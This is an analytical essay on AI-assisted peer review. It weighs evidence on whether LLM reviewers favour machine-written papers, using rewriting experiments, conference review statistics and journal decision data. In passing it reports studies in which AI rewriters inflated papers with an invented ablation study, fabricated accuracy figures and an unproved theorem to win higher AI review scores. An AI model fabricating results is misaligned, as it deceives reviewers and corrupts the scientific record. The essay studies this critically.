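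Besides counting words, the team read the original and rewritten versions of five papers side by side. Most changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions in the introductions. But some rewrites changed what the paper reported. One added an ablation study (an experiment that varies parts of a method to see which ones matter) with invented accuracy figures. Another added a theorem with no proof, and a third added a section of generic answers to reviewers' questions.

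The team chose these five at random from papers whose scores had risen by at least one point, so they can't show how common such inventions were across the 60. In these five, the rewriting changed the science as well as the prose, which may explain some of the largest gains. A reviewer that doesn't detect an invented ablation study will score the paper higher because it seems to contain more evidence, regardless of the prose.

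### Rewritten papers become more alike

Baumann and colleagues also found that rewriting made the papers more similar to one another. They converted each abstract and introduction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning and language of a text, and compared the embeddings in pairs. The average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

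They call this a large effect, with Cohen's *d* of 1.02. Here *d* seems to be the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, because it equals the reported test statistic divided by the square root of the number of pairs:

$$d = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{84.8}{\sqrt{6903}} = 1.02$$

A large *d* of this kind means that the change was consistent, but the change itself can still be small. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 85% of the pairs became more alike, typically by a few hundredths. The count of 6,903 pairs is odd, because 60 papers form only 1,770. It matches 118 documents, perhaps two versions each of 59 papers. Either way, each paper appears in many pairs, so the very small p-value overstates the certainty, though probably not enough to put the direction of the change in doubt.

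Baumann and colleagues fear that if authors rewrite their papers to please AI reviewers, scientific writing will converge on one style. The experiment shows that these rewriters push papers toward a common style, but not that the reviewers reward it. To show that, the team would have to check whether the papers that moved furthest toward the common style also gained the most. One human editor working on all 60 papers might also make them more alike.

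### Larger gains from GPT reviewers

The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which Baumann and colleagues describe as consistent with self-preference. It is consistent, but both rewriters were GPT models, so the comparison has two possible explanations:

$$\text{GPT gain} - \text{Claude gain} = \text{GPT's greater responsiveness to rewriting} + \text{premium for GPT text}$$

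Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT reviewers score the rewritten papers 0.6 points higher than the originals and Claude scores them 0.3 points higher. If GPT reviewers would also add 0.6 points for a rewrite by Claude, they respond more to rewriting in general and show no premium for GPT's writing. Separating these two effects requires rewrites by another company's model.

As a reviewer, GPT-5.1 gave larger gains to GPT-5.4's rewrites than to its own. Any boost it gave its own text was therefore smaller than GPT-5.4's advantage as a rewriter. The results don't rule out that GPT-5.1 favors text by any model from the same company.

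Li, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 papers, with the same instructions to present each paper favorably but preserve its methods and results. The table shows the average change in score across a standard and a strict review prompt.

| Reviewer | GPT-5.5's rewrites | Opus 4.8's rewrites | Opus's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.03 | +0.47 | 0.44 |
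| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.06 | +0.40 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.20 | +0.65 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.18 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.12 | +0.19 | 0.31 |

Every reviewer, including both GPT models, preferred Opus's rewrites. Opus's advantage was 0.31 with the Claude reviewer and averaged 0.31 with the two GPT reviewers. If reviewers favored text from their own company's models, the advantage would be larger with Claude.

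The exact match is partly luck, since the two GPT reviewers differ from each other by 0.28. GPT-5.5, the only reviewer that scored its own rewrites, also gave Opus the smallest advantage, as we would expect if it modestly favored its own writing. But rewriting in general changed its scores less than most reviewers' scores, which would also shrink the advantage. A same-company preference does appear in some other tasks. Żatuchin cites a study of four open-weight model families in which judges favored their own family's output by 3.4 to 8.4 points, although no judge scored its own text. For rewritten papers, the simpler explanation that rewriting affects some reviewers' scores more than others' is better supported.

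The table is also evidence against a general preference for machine wording, since both columns cover machine rewrites and GPT-5.5's gained almost nothing. In another part of the experiment, the two models rewrote each paper in 12 ways, changing six aspects of its presentation in opposite directions, such as more formal or plainer. The average change across all 12 was 0.003 points with the standard prompt and 0.020 with the strict one. If reviewers rewarded machine phrasing itself, rewrites in both directions should have scored higher. The average could still conceal a small reward if the unfavorable versions lost more than the favorable ones gained, but it would be unlikely to conceal one of 0.45 points.

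### Answers to the first review

Baumann and colleagues gave the rewriting model both the paper and an AI review of the original version, including the score, weaknesses and questions, which the model had to address. The gain therefore reflects both machine phrasing and answers to the reviewer's complaints. A human author who read the same review and clarified the same points might have gained as much.

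It is unclear whether the review mattered much. Li, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of rewriting with a review in between to two rounds without one. The versions with a review scored slightly lower in all four comparisons, by 0.008 to 0.067 points. But the same model wrote the review and did the rewriting, and it was strictly instructed to preserve the reported results when rewriting, so it could do little about a complaint that an experiment was missing.

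Reviews help more when a system can act on them. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises a paper's code, runs new experiments and updates the text. On 30 rejected or borderline ICLR papers, revision guided by reviews improved scores substantially more than revision with the same prompt in every round. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in the execution of the research but only 2 of 18 in its ideas.

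Baumann and colleagues' rewriter fell between these two cases. It could not run experiments, but it invented at least one. A reviewer that sees only the manuscript can't easily tell an invented ablation study from a real one, so an invented one may address a complaint just as well. This might help explain why their gain was much larger than that from GPT-5.5's rewrites. But the two studies also used different models and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

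Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rephrasing just the abstract raised AI scores for both human-written and AI-generated papers, although the new abstracts were no more predictable to an older language model than the originals.

### Whether rewriting improves a paper

An obvious objection is that the reviewers were right, because a clearer paper deserves a better score.

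Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make a manuscript more readable. But they argue that these rewrites added no experiments and served the AI reviewer's preferences rather than the substance, and that no human had checked them, although conferences hold authors responsible for everything in their papers. They add that papers would grow more alike even if the text became clearer.

These are good reasons not to submit an unchecked rewrite, but they don't show that the rewritten papers were no better. No human reviewers scored the two versions. Baumann and colleagues printed AI reviews of their own manuscript in the appendix. GPT-5.1's review rated the paper 8 out of 10 and correctly listed the lack of a blinded human evaluation as a weakness.

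There is good evidence that people can prefer a machine revision. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a system that revised the text of machine learning papers but was blocked from changing the tables of results. Three raters, who each had a relevant PhD or were working toward one, compared each original with its revision without knowing which was which. At least two of the three preferred the revision for 287 of 364 papers (79%). About 74% of individual votes favored the revision.

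This result does not apply directly to Baumann and colleagues' rewrites. *APRES* ran up to 120 revision steps per paper, guided by criteria that had predicted citations, whereas Baumann and colleagues used a single pass. A choice between two versions is also weak evidence of how many points the better one deserves. Zhao and colleagues concede that the revisions may have introduced inaccuracies, which a rater comparing the prose could easily miss.

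Models do much worse when a revision needs new research, so a rewritten paper can have better prose but worse science. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports a study by Luo and colleagues in which model revisions of 12 ICLR papers were much weaker than the human authors' final versions and sometimes contained fabricated results.

Li, Wang and colleagues found that changes in the overall score were only weakly related to changes in the review form's mark for presentation. In most configurations they were more closely related to the marks for soundness and contribution, although the rewriting models were instructed to preserve the research. This suggests that the AI reviewers were not rewarding clarity alone, since gains from clarity should appear mainly in the presentation mark.

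But people also let the writing affect their judgment of the research. In *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023), professional editors revised 30 papers by economics PhD students, and the students checked that the meaning had not changed. Thirty economists then each rated five original and five edited papers, never both versions of the same paper. They did not know about the editing, and only six guessed that the study was about writing. The edited papers scored 0.4 points higher for overall quality on an 11-point scale, and the economists were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference.

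The 0.4-point gain from human readers is very close to the 0.45 points that Baumann and colleagues got from AI reviewers, so the size of their gain alone is not evidence that AI reviewers respond abnormally to wording. But the AI gain looks larger relative to the spread of the scores. The economists' 0.4 points was a fifth of a standard deviation, while 0.45 points is around half a standard deviation on the spreads that Fichtl and colleagues found for AI reviewers. The economists also spent a median of only 4.5 minutes on each paper, and most of the students were not native English speakers, both of which probably increased the effect of editing.

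### The missing human edit

To find out whether AI reviewers reward machine wording or just good writing, a study would need a human edit of the same papers, as polished as the machine rewrite. AI and human reviewers would then have to score all the versions. Separate studies have covered parts of this design:

| | Human judges | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Human revision | Feld and colleagues: +0.4 points | *From peer review nuances to best practices*: higher scores for final versions from the larger models |
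| Machine revision | Zhao and colleagues: most raters preferred it for 79% of papers | Baumann and colleagues: +0.45 points |

The weakest evidence comes from AI scores of human revisions. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) compared first drafts with the authors' final versions at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. It tested two models from each of two families, and the larger model in each family scored the final versions higher. But authors change more than wording between submission and publication, and some of them probably used a model to revise.

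The four entries come from different papers, fields and scales, so nobody can subtract one from another. With all four from the same papers, the extra credit that AI reviewers give to machine wording would be

$$\text{premium} = \big[G_{\text{AI}}(m) - G_{\text{AI}}(h)\big] - \big[G_{\text{human}}(m) - G_{\text{human}}(h)\big]$$

where *G* is the gain over the original score, *m* is the machine rewrite and *h* the human edit. If AI reviewers reward only polish, both kinds of edit gain about the same and the premium is near zero. The second bracket corrects for any quality difference between the edits that human reviewers can see.

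The human editor and the model would need the same information, so either both or neither should see a review before editing. Someone would also have to check both edits for invented results. Writing experts could rate the two edits to confirm that they were equally polished. In the study by Feld and colleagues, writing experts rated the edited papers 1.22 points better written than the originals.

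Feld and colleagues' editors spent about six hours on each paper, so editing 60 papers would take about 360 hours, which is manageable. The human reviews would take far more work. Fichtl and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.9 points in human ratings. With that much variation, reliably detecting a quarter-point difference between two versions would take about 900 ratings of each, or somewhat fewer if the comparison is made within each paper.

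## Evidence from real conference reviews

At a real conference, authors and reviewers decide for themselves how much to use a model, whereas rewriting experiments control almost everything about a review. For *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean collected 32,260 papers and 126,835 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and from ICML in 2025. They looked for an interaction effect, the extra score when paper and review are both machine-assisted.

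Most of the useful evidence comes from ICLR, because few papers rejected by NeurIPS or ICML are public. Rejected papers made up fewer than 5% of those available from the two conferences.

### Detecting machine text

Conference data do not record who wrote what, so the team had to estimate it from word frequencies. They used a method by Liang and colleagues, which compares two reference collections: abstracts of computer science papers from before November 2023, and a model's paraphrases of those abstracts. For a new text with sentences $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the method finds the mixture of the two that best explains the words:

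$$\alpha = \text{the value of } a \text{ that maximizes } \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\big[(1-a)\,P(x_i) + a\,Q(x_i)\big]$$

Here $P(x_i)$ is the probability of a sentence under the human word frequencies, and $Q(x_i)$ is its probability under the machine ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the method tracked a single word that appears in 2% of human sentences and 22% of machine sentences. If the word appears in 5% of a paper's sentences, the best-fitting share of machine-written sentences is (5 − 2)/(22 − 2), or 15%.

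The team counted a paper or review as machine-assisted if α was above 15%. α is the estimated share of machine-like text, not the probability that a model was involved. A paper at 16% and one at 100% both count, so many papers in this group may be largely human-written. At ICLR 2025, 3.3% of papers and 26.7% of reviews were above the threshold.

The labels contain errors for at least two reasons. The reference texts are abstracts, but the team applied the method to full papers and reviews, which use different vocabulary. And the machine frequencies come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the method may miss text written by Claude or Gemini.

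### The apparent interaction effect

The average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 look like favoritism. "Human" here means only that the text was below the threshold.

| | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| Machine-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Human and machine-assisted papers both scored higher in LLM-assisted reviews than in human reviews, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for machine-assisted papers. Machine-assisted papers still scored lower than human papers, by 0.97 points in human reviews and 0.59 in LLM-assisted reviews. The 0.38-point difference between these gaps could mean that LLM-assisted reviewers favor machine text or that other reviewers penalize it.

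On ICLR's four-point scales, the interaction was 0.07 for presentation, 0.14 for contribution and 0.16 for soundness. If smoother prose caused the effect, the interaction should be largest for presentation.

Research areas differ in how much authors use LLMs and in how generously reviewers score, so the team adjusted for area with a regression:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X + \beta_2 T + \beta_3 XT + \text{area} + \text{noise}$$

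*X* is 1 for a machine-assisted paper and 0 otherwise, and *T* is 1 for a machine-assisted review and 0 otherwise. The product *XT* is 1 only when both are machine-assisted, so $\beta_3$ is the interaction effect. The estimates were −0.962 for $\beta_1$, +0.253 for $\beta_2$ and +0.376 for $\beta_3$. LLM-assisted reviews therefore scored human papers 0.253 points higher than human reviews did, and machine-assisted papers 0.253 + 0.376 = 0.629 points higher. The 95% interval for the interaction runs from 0.221 to 0.532, and the two years gave similar estimates when analyzed separately.

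Adjusting for area hardly changed the raw figure of 0.38, but papers in the same area can still differ greatly in merit, and the regression compares scores across papers. Only 685 of the 74,414 reviews were LLM-assisted reviews of machine-assisted papers. If those papers were better than the other machine-assisted ones, their higher scores would look like an effect of LLM-assisted reviewing.

### Two reviews of the same paper

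Most papers have several reviewers, which allows a fairer comparison. For each of the 10,945 ICLR papers with at least one human and one LLM-assisted review, the team subtracted the average human score from the average LLM-assisted score. This largely cancels out the paper's merit, which affects both scores.

LLM-assisted reviews scored the 405 machine-assisted papers 0.340 points higher than human reviews did, and scored the 10,540 human-written papers 0.244 points higher. The interaction effect, which is the difference between these two gaps, fell from 0.376 to 0.096 points.

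Almost all of the drop came from machine-assisted papers, for which the benefit of an LLM-assisted review fell from 0.629 to 0.340. For human papers, it fell only from 0.253 to 0.244. Human reviewers also seem to have liked the machine-assisted papers with LLM-assisted reviews better, but the study does not establish why.

The remaining interaction of 0.096 points has a p-value of 0.058 in a one-tailed test, which can only detect an effect in the expected direction. Sharma and colleagues had stated a two-sided hypothesis, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.12. A one-tailed p of 0.058 corresponds to an effect of 1.57 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.06 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to +0.22. These figures are approximate because the test compared ranks instead of averages. The data are compatible with no interaction or with one of 0.2 points, but not with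 the original 0.376.

### Working out the effect of leniency

Even the remaining 0.096 points may not reflect favoritism, because LLM-assisted reviewers were especially lenient toward weak papers, and a larger share of the machine-assisted papers were weak.

To measure quality, the team set aside one randomly chosen human review for each paper, grouped the papers by that review's score, and compared the remaining reviews. In the lowest group, with a score of 3 or less, LLM-assisted reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones. In the higher groups, the difference was close to zero. The lowest group contained 173 of the 333 machine-assisted papers (52%) but 2,595 of the 9,436 human papers (27.5%).

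Suppose that LLM-assisted reviewers add 0.45 points to every paper in the lowest group and nothing to any other paper, whoever wrote it. The average benefit would be:

- for machine-assisted papers, 0.52 × 0.45 = 0.234 points;
- for human papers, 0.275 × 0.45 = 0.124 points.

The difference is 0.11 points, slightly more than the observed 0.096, although nobody in this example favors machine text.

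The example gets the gap about right but not the levels. The observed benefits were 0.340 and 0.244, each about 0.11 points higher than predicted, so LLM-assisted reviewers must also have been somewhat lenient toward better papers. This matters because the gap depends on how much more lenient they were toward weak papers than toward the rest:

$$\text{gap} = (0.52 - 0.275) \times (\text{leniency in the lowest group} - \text{leniency elsewhere})$$

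Leniency of about 0.17 points elsewhere would reproduce the observed average for human papers. The gap would then be 0.245 × 0.28, or about 0.07 points. On these figures, leniency can explain most, and perhaps all, of the 0.096-point gap.

Leniency accounts for only 0.07 to 0.11 points of the original 0.376. The larger part disappeared when the team compared reviews of the same paper, before they took leniency into account, so it came from unexplained differences between the papers that did and did not receive LLM-assisted reviews. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research, therefore overstates the role of leniency when it describes the apparent favoritism as "shown to stem largely from general leniency toward low-quality work".

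### Papers of similar quality

If leniency toward weak papers were the full explanation, the interaction should disappear among papers of equal quality. The team repeated the same-paper comparison within each group. The last column below estimates the smallest interaction the test would find 80% of the time, based on the standard error derived above.

| Score of the review set aside | Machine-assisted papers | Human papers | Interaction | p-value | Smallest effect usually detectable |
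|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 173 | 2,595 | +0.038 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 66 | 2,723 | +0.082 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 65 | 2,831 | −0.090 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 8 or more | 29 | 1,287 | +0.369 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

None of the four results is significant, but none of the tests could have found an effect as small as 0.1 points, so combining the results is more informative. The average interaction, weighted by the number of machine-assisted papers, is +0.05 points, about half the figure before grouping. Nearly two-thirds of that comes from the 29 papers in the top group, and the average without them is +0.02.

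The grouping also corrects only partly for quality, because a single human score measures quality poorly. Baumann and colleagues found that two human scores of the same ICLR 2026 paper correlated at 0.18 before the reviewers discussed it. At that correlation, sorting papers by one score would remove only about a fifth of the 0.97-point difference between machine-assisted and human-written papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean used scores from after the discussion, which probably agree better, but much of the difference would remain.

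In the lowest group, human reviewers still scored machine-assisted papers about a point lower than human-written ones. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that reviewers penalize weak machine-assisted papers, but the machine-assisted papers in that group may have been weaker. If so, the remaining +0.05 would still include some leniency toward weak papers.

One result seems to contradict the leniency explanation. In separate regressions for each group, the interaction was only about 0.1 in the lowest group but about 0.5, and significant, among papers with middling scores of 5 or 6. The study's results section describes extra kindness toward machine-assisted papers of intermediate quality, but its takeaways attribute the effect to the weaker papers.

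The same-paper comparison is more trustworthy here because the regression again compares different papers. For the 131 machine-assisted papers with a score of 5 or 6, the two same-paper results average very close to zero, with a margin of error of about ±0.2. An effect of 0.5 at middle quality is therefore unlikely, but one of 0.2 is possible. Even an effect of 0.2 would matter, since most papers near the acceptance cutoff are in this range.

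### Accepted papers and other conferences

The interaction was also no longer significant when the team kept only accepted ICLR papers. Average scores in the four categories ranged from 6.41 to 6.55, and the regression estimate fell to +0.134. The team treats this as further evidence against favoritism and reports similar null results for NeurIPS and ICML.

| Papers | Rating scale | Interaction in the regression | p-value | Interaction within the same paper | p-value | Machine-assisted papers in the same-paper test |
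|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, all | 1–10 | +0.376 | < 0.001 | +0.096 | 0.058 | 405 |
| ICLR, accepted | 1–10 | +0.134 | 0.30 | +0.121 | 0.16 | 94 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 1–10 | +0.281 | 0.19 | +0.269 | 0.14 | 29 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1–6 | +0.183 | 0.031 | +0.151 | 0.096 | 66 |
| ICML 2025 | 1–5 | +0.085 | 0.39 | not reported | | |

The study's table supports a null result less strongly than its text does. In the same-paper comparison, the estimate for accepted ICLR papers is slightly larger than the one for all ICLR papers, but it is not significant because there are only 94 machine-assisted papers. The regression for NeurIPS 2025, which the main text lists as a null result, is significant at the 5% level.

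Every estimate in the table is positive. The same-paper results for all ICLR papers, NeurIPS 2024 and NeurIPS 2025 come from separate sets of papers, so they can be combined. Their p-values correspond to 1.57, 1.07 and 1.31 standard errors. Adding these and dividing by the square root of three gives 2.28, or a one-tailed p of about 0.01. Replacing the ICLR figure with the +0.05 that remains after grouping by quality gives a combined p of about 0.04.

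This is suggestive evidence of a small interaction. It would be stronger if the study had reported the same-paper result for ICML, and the samples of 29 and 66 papers are very small. But leniency toward weak papers explains the NeurIPS results less easily, because nearly all of those papers were accepted and LLM-assisted reviewers were hardly lenient toward the human-written ones.

Restricting a sample to accepted papers can also hide favoritism, because scores help decide which papers are accepted. Suppose a conference accepts papers with an average score of at least 6, and two machine-assisted papers each deserve 5.6. One gets a favorable LLM-assisted review that raises its average to 6.1, so it is accepted, while the other stays at 5.6 and is rejected. Only the first paper enters the sample, where 6.1 is not an unusually high score. This problem affects the regression more than the same-paper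 comparison, since two reviewers of an accepted paper can still disagree.

### Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o

The team had GPT-4o review papers from the same conferences on its own, to separate a model's judgment from its user's. They chose this older model because GPT-5's training data might have included the real reviews. They sampled 60 machine-assisted and 480 human-written papers from ICLR 2025.

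GPT-4o scored the machine-assisted papers 2.248 points higher than human reviewers had, and the human papers 1.623 points higher. The difference between these gaps, an interaction of 0.625 points (p = 0.002), is more than six times the figure for LLM-assisted reviews. The interaction disappeared among accepted papers, with estimates of −0.038 at ICLR, +0.025 at NeurIPS and +0.015 at ICML, each based on 75 machine-assisted and 300 human papers.

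Score compression explains this pattern well. GPT-4o gave almost every ICLR paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of how human reviewers rated it. In the ICLR 2025 regression, human reviewers scored machine-assisted papers 0.90 points below human-written ones, so a reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would show an interaction of 0.90. GPT-4o's interaction was smaller, at 0.625, which suggests that it scored machine-assisted papers slightly lower than human-written ones. Among accepted papers, human reviewers scored the two kinds about equally, so a reviewer that gave every paper the same score would show almost no interaction.

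Sharma and colleagues note that the interaction is about 85% smaller when a person is involved, at 0.096 instead of 0.625. This is because people's scores follow the quality of the papers better. It does not show that people remove most of a model's favoritism, since GPT-4o's figure contains little or none. Reviewers who use a model may lower its rating, ask it to be critical, or use it only to expand on their own notes.

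A model that is better than GPT-4o at telling good papers from bad ones, as GPT-5 was in the test by Fichtl and colleagues, should appear much less biased on the same mix of papers.

### What the same-paper comparison could miss

Errors in the labels make any real interaction look smaller. If the errors are random, the measured effect is

$$\text{measured} = \text{true} \times (p_1 - p_0) \times (q_1 - q_0)$$

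where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of flagged and unflagged papers that really are machine-assisted, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the same shares for reviews. Suppose that 90% of flagged papers and 10% of unflagged ones are machine-assisted, and that the figures for reviews are 80% and 20%. The measured effect would then be 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the true one, so 0.096 points could be a true effect of 0.2.

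The scores also date from after the authors' replies and the reviewers' discussion, because the conference website overwrites the original scores. According to earlier research that the team cites, 75 to 81% of reviews keep their initial score. The others tend to move toward agreement, which shrinks the differences between two reviews of the same paper.

Human scores are a less reliable measure of quality if human reviewers mark papers down for prose that sounds machine-written. Some papers would then be in the lowest group because of their style, and the apparent leniency of LLM-assisted reviewers toward weak research would partly reflect their not sharing that prejudice. Grouping by human scores would not hide the interaction completely, though, because the prejudice would also lower the scores of the other human reviewers, and the gap between them and the LLM-assisted reviewers would remain.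 A large penalty for prose alone is therefore hard to reconcile with an interaction near 0.05 points within the groups, unless LLM-assisted reviewers apply it too.

Reviewers choose whether to use an LLM. Those who do may be more generous, or more tolerant of machine-written prose because they also write with LLMs. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers.

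### Effects on decisions

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2025) also found that LLM-assisted reviews were lenient, using different detectors on reviews from ICLR 2024. When a human review and an LLM-assisted review gave the same paper different scores, the LLM-assisted score was higher in 53.4% of cases. Submissions near the acceptance cutoff were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if they had an LLM-assisted review. This comparison matched similar papers but did not randomly assign reviews, and it did not separate machine-assisted papers from human-written ones.

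Area chairs do not always follow LLM-assisted scores. Sharma, Joachims and Dean found that human reviews were on the same side of the cutoff as the final decision 77.7% of the time, compared with 73.8% for LLM-assisted reviews. Among papers with a score of 5, 91.6% of the LLM-assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision had favored accepting a rejected paper.

Area chairs use LLMs too. About 49% of the summaries they wrote for ICLR 2025 were above the 15% threshold. At the same average score and level of disagreement, papers with a machine-assisted summary had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. This may be because chairs use LLMs more often when writing acceptances, which are easier to summarize. When GPT-4o decided alone from the reviews, it accepted 44 of 230 papers, while the real chairs had accepted 107.

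### A randomized policy at ICML 2026

A randomized experiment avoids the problem that reviewers choose whether to use an LLM. The ICML 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, came closest to one. The policy a paper was reviewed under made almost no difference to its score.

Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed LLM use, 10% were randomly moved to the conservative policy, which banned it. Separately, 1,920 reviewers with no preference were assigned to one policy or the other. Within the 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, reviewers under the permissive policy scored 0.002 points higher on a six-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to +0.071.

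To see how much the policies changed LLM use, Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector. It classified 58.8% of reviews as human-written for papers moved to the conservative policy and 37.0% for papers under the permissive one. The permissive policy therefore added machine text to about 22% of reviews.

Dividing the policy's effect by that share gives a rough estimate of the effect of LLM use. The published statistics imply a score difference of 0.014 points, give or take 0.037. Dividing by 0.218 gives 0.06 points, give or take 0.17. This assumes that the policy affected scores only through LLM use and that Pangram's shares are accurate. The range includes small leniency effects, such as the 0.08 points on a five-point scale that Sharma, Joachims and Dean estimated for human papers at ICML 2025. The estimate also covers only the kinds of LLM use that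 the rules changed, so it doesn't reflect reviewers who would have a model write the whole review under either policy.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean had warned that ICML's system of matching authors and reviewers by their preferred policy could let in more weak machine-assisted papers. The overall acceptance rate was no higher under the permissive policy (26.5%) than under the conservative one (27.0%). But an increase among machine-assisted papers alone might not show in the overall rate, and Kim and colleagues did not report results by how a paper was written, so their experiment does not estimate the interaction effect.

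*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the two studies together as distinguishing reviewers' actual judgment from "authorship and policy labels". That description is accurate for the two taken together, but only the study by Sharma, Joachims and Dean tested authorship.

Splitting the ICML papers afterward by whether they were machine-written would probably not help much. If 9% of them were mostly machine-written, about 150 of those would be among the papers moved to the conservative policy. Because the policy changed only about a fifth of reviews, the experiment could reliably detect an interaction only if it was about 0.8 points or larger. A better test would randomly assign some papers an extra LLM review and compare its scores for machine-assisted and human-written papers of known quality.

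### Papers and reviews at ICLR 2026

ICLR 2026 would be a good place to repeat the analysis, because machine text was much more common that year. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram's detector found more than 50% AI text in 9% of submissions, including several hundred papers that seemed to be fully AI-generated. Papers with more AI text received lower scores, and reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores.

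The lower average scores for AI papers don't show how AI reviewers scored them, because the averages combine all the reviews, most of which a detector did not label fully AI-generated. If human reviewers scored AI papers much lower and AI reviewers scored them slightly higher, the overall average would still fall. Emi therefore can't conclude from these averages that the data contradict earlier findings that LLMs prefer their own writing. Emi published results by type of paper and by type of review, but not for each combination of the two.

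Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) nevertheless reports that AI reviews graded AI papers a whole point more harshly. This is probably a misreading of the chart of scores for all reviews. Emi's post contains no separate figure for AI reviews of AI papers.

*MELD* (2026), which introduces another detector, includes two related analyses. The first ranked ICLR papers by how machine-like their abstracts were. Acceptance rates were about the same across the nine least machine-like tenths and lower in the most machine-like tenth. The second compared papers with similar ratings and found that acceptance rates for those with a larger share of reviews flagged as machine-written differed by −0.8 to +5.5 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Neither analysis tested whether machine-written reviews favored machine-written papers.

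Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI scores on the 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time but the higher average AI score only 71% of the time. Part of the human scores' advantage may come from averaging, since most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones.

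No published study seems to have combined Pangram's labels for papers and reviews at ICLR 2026, though the labels and reviews are public. If 9% of the 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews are mostly machine-written, the sample would include about 720 such papers, compared with 405 machine-assisted papers in the earlier study. If scores vary about as much as they did in that study, comparing human and AI reviews of the same paper could detect an interaction of about 0.12 points.

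The result could depend heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two of them on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers:

| Label | Pangram's EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person and refined by an LLM | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows which reviews a model actually wrote or helped write. The two detectors agree fairly well that many reviews involve a model, but not on how many a model wrote entirely. This matters because reviews written entirely by a model are meant to represent LLM reviewers, and those written partly by one, LLM-assisted reviews. Anyone comparing scores by AI use in both papers and reviews should therefore repeat the analysis with each detector's labels. From ICLR 2027 on, the mandatory statements on AI use that Leysen and colleagues studied could also affect the scores.

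## How human editors and reviewers rate machine-written submissions

Human judges have so far tended to rate machine-written papers less favorably, which would be unexpected if AI reviewers scored those papers higher because they were better. Human reviewers scored ICLR's machine-assisted papers about a point below the rest in 2024 and 2025, and annotators in the simulated conference, who compared 15 pairs, chose the human paper somewhat more often.

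More detailed evidence comes from *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews at the management journal *Organization Science* from January 2021 to February 2026. All four researchers are editors of the journal, so they could include the papers it rejected, which outsiders rarely see.

### Decisions at a management journal

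The team measured machine text with Pangram, which gave each abstract a score from 0 to 100%. For short texts like abstracts, the score combines Pangram's confidence that a model was involved with its estimate of how much the model contributed, so 70% doesn't mean that a model wrote 70% of the words. In a check on 230 full manuscripts, abstracts that scored above 70% usually belonged to papers with a lot of machine text throughout, though individual papers varied a lot.

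The team computed the detector scores afterward, so the editors made their decisions without seeing them. The table covers submissions since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. An editor can reject a paper without review (a desk rejection) or send it to reviewers. The good outcome of a first round is an invitation to revise and resubmit.

| Machine-text score | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise | Invited to revise, among reviewed papers with a decision |
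|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 22.6% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 24.5% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 15.3% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. It excludes papers that had gone to reviewers but had received neither a rejection nor an invitation, presumably because the journal was still handling them. These made up 32% of the reviewed papers in the top band (46 of 144) but only 6% in the lowest. Including them makes the top band's rejection rate after review look low, at 57.6% compared with 72.5% in the lowest band.

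Journals desk-rejected 62% of papers scoring above 30% and 43% of those scoring below, a gap of 19 percentage points. Gartenberg and colleagues write that the gap is nearly 30 points, but that is true only of the top band of scores.

Detection errors probably make the gaps look smaller than they are. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged about 3% of human-written reviews that a model had only polished. If the same rate held for abstracts, and every human author had used a model to polish theirs, about 130 of the 473 papers in the top band would be human-written papers placed there by mistake. These papers would have better prospects and so raise the band's average.

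### Which authors submit machine-written papers

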